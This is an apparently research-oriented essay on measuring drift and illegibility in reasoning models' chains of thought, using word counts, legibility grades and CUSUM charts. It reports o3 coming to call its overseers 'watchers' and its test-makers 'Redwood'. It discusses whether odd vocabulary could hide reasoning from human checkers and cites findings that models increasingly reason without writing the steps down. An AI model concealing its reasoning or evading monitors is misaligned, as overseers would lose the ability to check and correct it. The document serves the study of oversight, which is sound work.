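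The average of 0.55% foreign script could come from a few sensible substitutions in every trace. If all the traces are the same length, it could also come from one trace in 100 being 55% foreign script and the rest being entirely English. Reporting the share of traces that contain any foreign script, and the share of foreign tokens that fall inside loops, would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

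The figures also compare finished models, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have learned the habit from fine-tuning examples rather than in reinforcement learning.

### Old words with new referents

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They followed o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Early checkpoints rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later checkpoints used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to something outside the task's scenario, such as whoever was overseeing or grading the model. The word "reward" showed the same pattern.

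The counts come from five test scenarios, most of which give the model an incentive to deceive someone or break a rule. Talk of being watched is expected in such scenarios, so the counts don't show how common these words are in everyday use. They are better evidence of change over training, because the scenarios are the same throughout.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to spot words like "watchers". They contrast these with "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes fill o3's degenerate passages. Words of the second kind show up as extreme outliers when word frequencies in the traces are compared with those in general web text. "Watchers" is less likely to stand out because it looks natural in a story about oversight.

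The name of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, is a similar case. Across the five scenarios, o3 used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but attributed the test to Redwood Research. In any one trace, this looks like a factual mistake.

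A frequency count measures how often a word occurs but not what it refers to. If "scoreboard" occurs 100 times per million tokens at two checkpoints, but refers to the grader in 10 of those uses at the first and 80 at the second, its share of the text hasn't changed, so it adds nothing to the KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence. In o3's traces the counts rose as well, but a rising count can still understate the change in meaning. If the word rises from 100 to 300 uses per million tokens while the share that refer to the grader rises from 10% to 80%, the word becomes three times as common but the new sense becomes 24 times as common.

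Sampling a word's uses in context can show whether its meaning has shifted. An analyst draws 100 uses of the word at random from each checkpoint, keeps a few sentences on either side, and hides which checkpoint each came from. Readers then label each use as referring to something inside the task, to a grader or overseer, or to nothing they can identify. With 100 uses per checkpoint, a rise from 10% to 25% in one label is nearly three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Taking only one use from each trace helps keep the sample independent, because a word often keeps the same sense throughout a trace.

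The analyst still has to choose which words to sample. Candidates include words whose counts have risen and words whose neighbouring words have changed. A language model can do much of the labelling, but people should check some of its labels because it may assign the dictionary sense to a word used in an unusual way.

For some words, most uses may fall into the "can't identify" group. In Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a podcast interview, Schoen discusses o3's use of words such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions", whose meanings shift with context and never become fixed. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI*, a Chinese article about the interview, gives Schoen's estimate that such words are close to their English meaning about a third of the time and otherwise too vague to identify. This estimate is an impression from extensive reading, and a blind sample like the one above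 could test it.

### The dispute over what odd words do

Researchers disagree about whether the odd words serve a purpose. They might be useless by-products of training, a way of saving tokens, or a private vocabulary that helps the model reason. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) sets out six possible explanations, several of which may apply at once, and what each would predict.

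| Explanation | Effect of removing the odd words | Other prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A more efficient language | Performance falls a lot | Word frequencies resemble Zipf's law |
| Useless residue | Little or no effect | The words barely influence other tokens |
| Filler that breaks up repetitive thinking | Performance falls somewhat | The words come in long runs, and less often in models that can use tools |
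| Deliberate concealment | None given | More odd words when a person is likely to be checking |
| Random drift | None given | Penalising odd language costs no performance |
| Conflict between learned habits | None given | Odd words on unfamiliar questions, with no big rise over training |

Some of these explanations fit o3 poorly. According to the notes for Cognitive Revolution, the odd vocabulary rose sharply during training, which would not be expected if a conflict between habits caused it. It also rose faster on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, than on alignment tasks. A model trying to hide its reasoning would have less cause to do so on a science question than on an alignment task.

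The case for residue is that training can reinforce a pointless verbal slip that happened to follow good reasoning, as with "pivot" in the earlier example. Informal experiments with o3 offer some support. One user put words such as "disclaim" and "marinade" into a prompt, and o3 ignored them and did the task. When the user replaced them with random words, o3 remarked on the nonsense and the words affected its answer. Another user asked o3 to work out what a string of its own odd words meant. It tried ciphers and letter counts but didn't find a meaning, and at one point it wrote the same 14 words 14 times in a row.

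These experiments test the effect of the words when a user supplies them. They are weaker evidence about the effect when o3 writes the words itself, because OpenAI's models keep their reasoning and their messages to users in separate channels. A model could use a word in one channel without being able to explain it in the other.

Schoen has since reported that repetitive strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" are far less common in o3's traces from before its safety training. If that holds generally, later training produced most of o3's nonsense, and slow drift under an answer-only reward is a poor explanation for it. The earlier traces still contain "Redwood", "watchers" and an odd use of "Myself", so they are better evidence about how answer-only rewards affect language.

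The argument for compression is that developers often penalise long traces, as DeepSeek did with V3.2, which rewards a model for using fewer tokens. In an informal analysis of V3.2's logic-puzzle traces, the text grew terser as each trace went on. It lost forms of the verb "to be" and the spaces after commas, and a Chinese word occasionally appeared in an English sentence.

Much of this shorthand saved no tokens, though. V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each abbreviation takes two tokens and the full word takes one. One 92-token passage would have taken 89 tokens with the words written out. Another trace contained a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that is pronounced the same as the right one. People who type Chinese by sound easily make this mistake, but that doesn't explain it in a model that generates characters directly.

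According to the analysis, V3.2 was imitating the hurried notes people write for themselves. This is a convincing argument against a newly invented code, but a less convincing one against compression in general. Leaving out "is" and "are" saves tokens, so a length penalty could have favoured a note-like style. If the style comes from such notes, V3.2's terse passages would look like drift when compared with published solutions, but perhaps not when compared with private notes.

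Those who think the words serve a function can point to how they are used. "Watchers" came to refer to overseers more and more consistently, and the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's traces often fitted their sentences. Schoen reads "craft" as the verb for turning private reasoning into a message for the user, as in "let's craft message to final". The capitalised "Myself" is more disputed. Schoen thinks it often means the part of the model that writes the trace, as opposed to the "ChatGPT" that users talk to, while a critic found that "I" could replace it in most cases. Even Schoen only compares the vocabulary to a person's notes to themselves, which is a weaker claim than saying o3 has invented a language.

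Jose, whose study graded the legibility of traces from 14 models, took a position between these views in a reply to 1a3orn. Jose suggested that the odd words may carry no meaning but still help a little, perhaps because every extra token gives the model another round of computation. If so, removing them should slightly reduce performance.

Jose also pointed out that a model that wrote these words throughout its training may do worse in the removal test just because the edited text differs from what it wrote in training. A small drop in performance therefore wouldn't show that the words were useful. Deleting the same number of ordinary filler words from other traces would give some idea of how much the editing itself lowers performance.

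Sceptics note that many other companies' models, including some more capable than o3, write traces much closer to normal English. If so, strong reasoning doesn't require odd words, and o3's are probably an accident of how OpenAI trained it. Schoen replies that other developers may have made their traces readable, either by rewarding readability directly or by fine-tuning on readable traces from earlier models. A critic objects that the same reply could be made about any readable model, so it is unclear what evidence would count against Schoen's view. Settling the matter would require training details that companies mostly keep private.

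The words may not all have the same explanation. "Disclaim" repeated fifty times is probably residue, but "watchers" in "watchers might check" is used as an ordinary noun. 1a3orn suggests that a word could begin as residue and acquire a use later in training. Counting how often a word directly follows itself would help separate repetitive loops from other uses.

### Who gets to read the traces

Users of production models normally don't see raw reasoning traces. Apollo has access to them through its work with OpenAI and other developers. Users may get a summary written by another model, but counting the words in summaries mostly measures the summariser's vocabulary. Techno 之王 describes a comparison of summaries with raw traces that researchers had extracted from several companies' models. In one example, a complaint about an annoying task in the raw trace became excitement about a challenge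 in the summary.

The researchers obtained those traces through a weakness that the companies have since fixed. Outsiders otherwise depend largely on published excerpts. An excerpt can show that a strange phrase occurred, but not how many traces lacked it, and people are more likely to publish a trace if it is strange.

Even people with access to the reasoning traces can't read everything. Cognitive Revolution reports that in one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a single attempt produced a trace of about 100 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading it would take about 5,000 hours. A program can count the words in a trace that long, but nobody could give it the kind of manual review that turned up "watchers".

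### Reasoning that never becomes text

A model can work out part of an answer without writing the steps down, and word counts can't measure that reasoning. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

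The institute used mathematics problems to measure how much models can do without written working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the models took.

Models' ability to reason without written steps grows for different reasons than language drift does. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do this better when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. A developer could therefore prevent all drift during reinforcement learning and still end up with a model that leaves more of its reasoning unwritten.

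Reasoning text can seem closer to human writing when a model leaves some of its reasoning unwritten. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens on a hard problem, including 20 odd words, and its successor solves the same problem in 500 tokens with one odd word. The rate of odd words is the same, and the number per problem has fallen from 20 to 1, but the reader may have lost most of the reasoning. Tracking the length of traces on a fixed set of problems would show that the text had shrunk, but not whether the model had cut padding or stopped writing down steps it still carries out.

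## Detecting slow drift with pooled text and with scores for single traces

Pooled word counts are better for finding drift spread thinly across many traces, while single-trace scores are better for finding rare but severe failures. How much text each method needs depends on the size of the change. For example, if training triples the rate of a rare word from 1 to 3 uses per 100,000 tokens, the average number of uses in a 5,000-token trace rises from 0.05 to 0.15.

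### One trace or ten thousand

A trace contains the word 0.05 times on average before the change and 0.15 times after it. If the uses are independent, 4.9% of traces (1 − e^(−0.05)) contain the word at least once before the change, and 13.9% (1 − e^(−0.15)) do after it.

A trace that contains the word is nearly three times as likely to occur after the change as before it. But 86% of the later traces don't contain the word, and its absence is almost no evidence either way. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the general limit. The total variation between two sources is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between their probabilities. If a text is equally likely to come from either source, no method can have an error rate below

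½ · (1 − total variation)

Based on this word alone, the total variation distance between the old and new traces is 0.09, so the best possible guess about whether a single trace is old or new is right only 54.5% of the time.

Ten thousand traces contain 50 million tokens, so the expected count rises from 500 to 1,500. The standard error of the difference is √(500 + 1,500), or about 45, so the rise is about 22 standard errors. With only 180 traces from each checkpoint, the expected rise is still three standard errors, and with 500 it is five, roughly the Bonferroni threshold for a search through 20,000 words. If the word became only 10% more common, it would take about 38,000 traces from each checkpoint to reach three standard errors.

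*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) works out how detection improves with the number of texts. The paper is about telling human text from machine text, but the same mathematics applies to text from two checkpoints. It measures success by the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random text from one source above a random text from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. If the total variation δ between the sources is 0.1 for a single text, no detector can exceed an AUROC of about 0.6 on one text. As the number of independent texts from the same source grows, this limit approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples it. Dependence between the texts raises the number further.

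Some of their experiments support the theory better than others. A simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.73 with one text and 0.97 with two. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves, a second independent text should only raise the AUROC to about 0.81. The same passage can occur in many pairs, so the classifier may have seen some of the test passages during training. Their tests of ready-made detectors are more convincing, because those detectors were trained on other data. The detectors' AUROC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9 as the texts got longer.

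### Bursts and repeated prompts

The 22 standard errors assume that each use of the word is independent. If a trace that uses the word tends to use it ten times, the 500 and 1,500 uses come from only about 50 and 150 traces. The difference is then 100 traces that use the word, with a standard error of about 14, so the rise is about 7 standard errors. That is still clear, but reaching three standard errors takes a sample of 1,800 traces instead of 180.

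In ordinary English, bursts can greatly raise the count at which a word is unusually frequent. Lijffijt (2011), in *Analyzing word frequencies in large text corpora*, compared two tests for this in a text of 2,000 words. At the 1% level, "I" has to occur 29 times if the test assumes that uses are independent, but 110 times under a bootstrap test that allows for clustering. For the word "for", which is about as common but more evenly spread, the thresholds are 29 and 37. A reasoning word such as "wait" may well cluster as "I" does, since a model that is stuck repeatedly revises its reasoning.

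Traces on the same prompt also resemble one another. "Pivot" is a technical term in solving systems of linear equations, so ten traces on one such problem may all contain it. If there are m traces per prompt and their counts have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent traces. With ten traces per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8, and a result of 22 standard errors becomes one of 13. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for analysing model evaluations, cites a finding that standard errors that account for repeated sampling can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report.

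Resampling by prompt allows for both problems without a formula:

1. Group the traces by prompt, keeping those from both checkpoints together.
2. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some prompts will come up more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the change in the word's rate from the traces for those prompts.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval for the change.

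Each bootstrap draw takes all the traces for a prompt, so bursts and similar traces stay together. This resampling gives a confidence interval, which random relabelling doesn't. The number of prompts limits the precision. Ten thousand traces on 30 competition problems provide only 30 independent units, so a few hundred new problems would improve precision more than another 10,000 traces on the old ones. The choice of test can also affect what a study concludes about vocabulary over time. *CEECing the baseline* illustrates this by comparing a log-likelihood test with a bootstrap over whole texts.

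### One bad trace in ten thousand

Now suppose the vocabulary stays the same, but one trace in 10,000 is gibberish. If traces are equally long, the bad one makes up 0.01% of the text. It raises the Jensen–Shannon divergence most if it shares no words with the others. Each of its words is then half as frequent in the midpoint distribution as in the new corpus, which makes the log-ratio 1 bit. The formula gives the new corpus a weight of ½, so the divergence rises by 0.0001 × ½, or 0.00005 bits.

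A permutation test that moves whole traces between two equal groups also cannot detect a single bad trace. The trace is always in one group or the other, and it adds about the same amount to the divergence either way. The counts for individual words might reveal it, for instance if the trace repeats "disclaim" 5,000 times. But resampling by prompt correctly treats those repetitions as a single event, so this safeguard against bursts also hides a failure confined to one trace.

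The table compares the two cases for 10,000 traces from each checkpoint. The legibility grade runs from 0 to 4, and all the normal traces are graded 4.

| Measure | One word triples | One trace is gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of a single trace | No change | Falls to 0 for the bad trace |
| Mean grade | No change | Falls by 0.0004 |
| Pooled Jensen–Shannon divergence | Rises by 0.000004 bits | Rises by at most 0.00005 bits |
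| Count of each word | 22 standard errors, or 7 with bursts | One event |

The pooled divergence is nearly useless in both cases.

Single-trace grades can find the gibberish, but when the failure is this rare, false flags can outnumber true ones. Schnell describes a detector that correctly classifies 95% of human texts and 95% of machine texts. If 1% of the texts come from a machine, only 16% of its flags are correct. For a failure that affects one trace in 10,000, the same detector would raise about 500 false flags for every true one. Gibberish is easier to recognise than machine authorship, so a good grader should do much better. If it flagged one normal trace in 1,000, someone would have to read about 11 flagged traces to find the bad one, which is practical.

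Error rates measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. Schnell describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly attributed an average of 61.3% of the essays to AI. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors apparently flagged predictable wording, which writing in a second language tends to have. A legibility grader could make a similar mistake by treating dense notation or a switch of language as nonsense.

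Finding one bad trace is also much easier than showing that such traces have become more common. Suppose the rate of gibberish traces rises from 1 to 3 in 10,000 between two checkpoints, and the grader also flags one normal trace in 1,000. Flags then rise from about 11 to 13 per 10,000 traces, and detecting that rise at three standard errors takes about 540,000 traces from each checkpoint. If people read the flagged traces and discard the false alarms, 90,000 per checkpoint are enough.

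### Averaging the scores

Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* grades the legibility of traces from 14 models, and the grades show how much single-trace scores can reveal when the damage is obvious. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, while Claude models were more legible. Larger models tended to write less legible traces than smaller models trained in the same way. Traces also became less legible as questions got harder, so reading them may be least reliable on hard questions, where people most need to do it.

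Jose also cut traces off at a legibility threshold and had the models answer from what was left. Accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the illegible parts helped the models answer correctly, but the cut would also remove any legible reasoning that came later. Cutting legible traces off at the same points would show how much of the loss comes from shortening alone.

The link with difficulty might partly reflect length, if harder questions lead to longer traces. Suppose a model lapses into nonsense once every 10,000 tokens on average, regardless of the question. About 18% of its 2,000-token traces would contain a lapse, compared with 63% of its 10,000-token traces. A grader that marks a trace down for any lapse would then score the model as less legible on hard questions, even though its rate of lapses per token is the same.

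Comparisons between models rely on averages of single-trace scores. Such an average is also a corpus-level measure, and it can detect slow drift if the score responds to the drift at all. For example, if the share of traces graded 3 instead of 4 rises from 10% to 11%, no single grade shows the change, but with about 17,000 traces from each checkpoint, the change is three standard errors. The average still misses drift toward words that graders accept, such as "pivot".

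Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, averaged a different kind of score over 84,396 traces from 12 models. They gave weaker models the first part of each trace and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the correct answer, much as Sullivan and Koller did. More accurate reasoning models tended to write traces that were less useful to the weaker models, with a correlation of −0.39. The correlation was still −0.37 after controlling for trace length, which ranged from an average of 686 tokens for one model to 5,716 for another. They used only problems that all the reasoning models had solved, so differences in which problems each model could solve did not affect the comparison.

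Their score can show that a change in writing makes reasoning harder to use, which word counts can't. It would miss odd vocabulary that did not stop the weaker model from finding the answer. As with the average for foreign script, a mean legibility grade of 3.9 could come from one trace in ten getting a 3 or one in forty getting a 0. Developers should therefore also publish the share of traces at each grade.

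### The same problem in scientific writing

Similarly, researchers who estimate how much scientific text comes from language models can either classify each document and count the positives or estimate the share from pooled word frequencies.

The share of documents a classifier flags differs from the share a model wrote, and adding more documents doesn't remove this error. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of model-written documents and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 10% of the documents are model-written, it will flag 14% of the total, 9.5% correctly and 4.5% wrongly. The error rates can be used to correct the estimate, but only if they hold for the new documents.

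Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used pooled frequencies to study peer reviews at AI conferences. They had a language model write reviews of papers from before ChatGPT, and measured how often each adjective occurred in the model's sentences and in human ones. They then estimated what share of the sentences in newer reviews were model-written by finding the share that best explained the adjectives in those reviews. For example, if they used a single adjective that occurs in 1% of human sentences, 10% of model sentences and 1.9% of the new sentences, the model's share would be (1.9 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 10%.

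They tested the method on mixtures with a known share of model text and compared it with three ways of classifying single texts. The table gives the errors in the estimated share, in percentage points.

| Method | Reviews like the training data | Reviews from another conference |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled word frequencies | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Best single-text classifier | 6.2 | 11.2 |

The pooled estimate for the ICLR conference was 1.6% in the last reviews before ChatGPT's release and 10.6% a year later. The first figure is a no-drift baseline, since the true share was presumably close to zero. Reviews for Nature journals showed no significant rise.

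The method depends on having the right sample of model text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) lists estimates from many such studies. For computer science abstracts in early 2024, Liang and colleagues estimated a share of 18%, while another group using a similar method got 35%. By September 2024, Liang and colleagues' estimate had risen to 23%, compared with 9% for abstracts in Nature journals. Language drift is harder to measure this way, because nobody has a sample of the drifted language before the drift happens.

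Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, did not need such a sample. They counted the share of biomedical abstracts that contained each word and extended a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 shares to get an expected share q for 2024. They compared this with the actual share p in two ways. The ratio p/q picks out rare words such as "delves", which was 28 times as common as expected, while the gap p − q picks out common words such as "potential", whose share was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected.

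Each gap is a lower bound on the share of abstracts that a language model helped to write, because some of those abstracts won't contain the word. Combining words gives a better bound. The share of abstracts with at least one of 222 rare marker words was 11.1 percentage points above expectation, and the share with at least one of ten common words was 11.0 points above. The two sets have no words in common, so their agreement makes the estimate more credible.

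Holzwarth and colleagues improved the bound by noting that human authors would have used the word in some of the assisted papers anyway. The share of assisted papers is then at least

(p − q) / (1 − q)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%, so at least 25% of abstracts had help from a model. Using a large set of words and full papers instead of abstracts raised the estimate to 89%. But finding "these" in a single abstract would have told a reader almost nothing about who wrote it.

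This reasoning needs care when applied to drift. If the share of traces containing a word rises from 4.9% to 13.9%, the formula gives 9.5% as the minimum share of traces that changed. In scientific writing, it makes sense to separate papers written with a model's help from those written without it. But training changes the whole model, so every trace may have become slightly more likely to contain the word.

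A second word can help tell these possibilities apart. Suppose two unrelated words both change as in the example. If the change affects all traces equally, about 1.9% of later traces will contain both words. If it affects only 9.5% of traces and those always contain both words, about 9.7% of later traces will contain both. Clustering like this would be a good reason to find and read the affected traces.

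### Watching a training run

Drift is slow, so developers have to repeat the comparison at many checkpoints. Suppose the word's rate rises from 1 to 3 per 100,000 tokens in 20 equal steps, with 10,000 traces at each checkpoint. On average, each checkpoint differs from the previous one by at most about 1.5 standard errors. The rise from the first checkpoint is 3 standard errors after two steps and 22 by the end. Developers should therefore keep the baseline fixed, because resetting it would hide the total drift, just as resetting the reference of a KL penalty hides the total divergence.

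A common rule for repeated measurements is to raise an alarm when one of them is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. This works well for sudden, large changes but discards the evidence from earlier checkpoints. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps it. If z is the latest measurement's distance above the baseline in standard deviations, the running sum is

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − k)

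and the chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sum tend to fall when nothing has changed. If three checkpoints in a row are one standard deviation above the baseline and k is 0.25, the sum goes to 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. A matching sum detects falls.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to detect, so k is 0.25 for a lasting shift of half a standard deviation. The next table combines Bourazas's formulas with figures from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* and from tables by the statistics software company SAS. All the charts test for both rises and falls.

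| Rule | Average checkpoints before it catches the shift | Average checkpoints between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard deviations | 155 | 370 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 5 | 17 | 71 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25, h = 8 | 29 | 368 |

With a threshold of 5, the chart raises an alarm an average of about 17 checkpoints after the shift. That is sooner than the 20 checkpoints suggested by the sum's average rise of 0.25 per checkpoint, because the sum can't fall below zero. But this threshold also gives about five times as many false alarms as the three-standard-deviation rule. A threshold of 8 makes the comparison fair because the two rules then have almost the same rate of false alarms. At that threshold, the chart takes an average of 29 checkpoints to detect the shift, while the three-standard-deviation rule takes 155.

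For a shift of three standard deviations, the simple rule is slightly faster than a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, taking 2.0 checkpoints on average instead of 2.6. Engineers often run both kinds of chart for this reason. Developers can also generate four times as many traces per checkpoint, which turns a shift of half a standard deviation into a shift of one full standard deviation. The same CUSUM catches a shift of that size after about 10 checkpoints.

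A CUSUM can also run on single traces, using counts instead of standard deviations. For a word whose expected count per trace goes from 0.05 to 0.15, Bourazas's formula gives an allowance of (0.15 − 0.05)/ln 3, or 0.091. Each trace adds its number of uses to the running sum and subtracts 0.091. If the uses are independent, a threshold of 8.4 keeps false alarms at least 10,000 traces apart on average. Once the word's rate has tripled, the sum rises by 0.059 per trace on average and reaches the threshold after about 140 traces. Watching 20,000 equally rare words with the same overall false-alarm rate would raise the threshold to about 17.4 and the detection time to about 300 traces.

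Bursts make this version of the chart unreliable, because a single trace with ten uses of a word raises the sum from zero to 9.9 and sets off the alarm by itself. Counting each trace at most once per word prevents this, provided the allowance is recalculated for the shares of traces that contain the word.

An inaccurate baseline is a less obvious problem. If the baseline comes from one sample of the same size as the later ones, its error has a standard deviation of 1 on the chart's scale. This error shifts every later measurement by the same amount, so the sum keeps growing if the error exceeds the allowance of 0.25, which happens about 80% of the time. A baseline sample 100 times as large reduces that chance to about 1%.

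Correlation between successive measurements also causes false alarms. Bourazas describes a chart that should give a false alarm every 200 measurements on average, but gives one every 38 when each measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. Successive checkpoints share most of their training history, so a word's rate may rise for a while and then fall back. Repeating the training run with other random seeds would show how much of this variation is normal.

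CUSUM charts did poorly in one recent test on language models. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed its alarm rules on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM detected deliberately introduced drift in 6 of 18 conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule on another score detected it in 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without that drift. The conversations were short, with 33 turns in which to detect the drift, and the drift was in performance, not wording. The result is still a good reason to set thresholds separately for each model.

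The same study found that performance began to decline at the first turn as the conversation history grew, so a baseline taken from the opening turns would already include some of the decline. Similarly, an early training checkpoint may already have drifted, so the baseline for training should come from before the first reinforcement learning update.

### Changes that look like drift

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for this kind of monitoring after release as well, but points out that prompts, tools and users can change along with the model. An alarm therefore shows that the text has changed but doesn't identify the cause.

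A shift in the mix of tasks can produce the entire rise in the central example. Suppose a model uses a word 0.5 times per 100,000 tokens in mathematics and 5 times in coding. If coding rises from 11% to 56% of the text, the pooled rate goes from 1 to 3 without any change in the model. Similarly, the count for "goblin" in ChatGPT depended on how many users had chosen the Nerdy personality. A developer can correct for such shifts by calculating the rate for each task separately and combining the rates using fixed weights, but only for tasks the developer can identify.

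Longer traces can also raise the share of traces that contain a marker word. If traces grow from 5,000 to 15,000 tokens and the word's rate per token stays the same, the share rises from 4.9% to 13.9%, as it would if the rate had tripled and the length had stayed the same. Holzwarth and colleagues had this problem with papers. They estimated model use at 54% from whole Methods sections but 32% from random 255-word excerpts of them. Some of that gap is real, because authors may use a model for only part of a section, but a marker word is also more likely to appear in a longer text.

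Rates per token remove the simplest effect of length, but not every effect. For example, a model may restate the problem at the start and check its answer at the end, so a longer middle changes the overall mix of words. Comparing only the first 1,000 tokens of each trace, and then only the last 1,000, helps to separate this effect from a change in wording. Training may also have made the traces longer, so a developer should report the change in length as well as correct for it.

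The kind of word that changes can help identify the cause. Kobak and colleagues found 189 words that were used unusually often in 2021, nearly all of them about subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". For 2024 they found 382, and nearly all were style words. In reasoning traces, a rise in "triangle" and "radius" suggests more geometry problems, while a rise in "notably" or "pivot" across many subjects is harder to explain by a change in subject matter. The distinction between subject and style fails for words like "watchers", which name something in the story but refer to something outside it.

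A more direct check is to rerun the frozen original model whenever a new checkpoint is tested, with the same prompts, sampling settings and software. If the original model's count for a word rises too, the set-up has changed. This check roughly doubles the amount of sampling, and it can miss a change that affects the two models differently, such as a new instruction that only the trained model has learned to follow.
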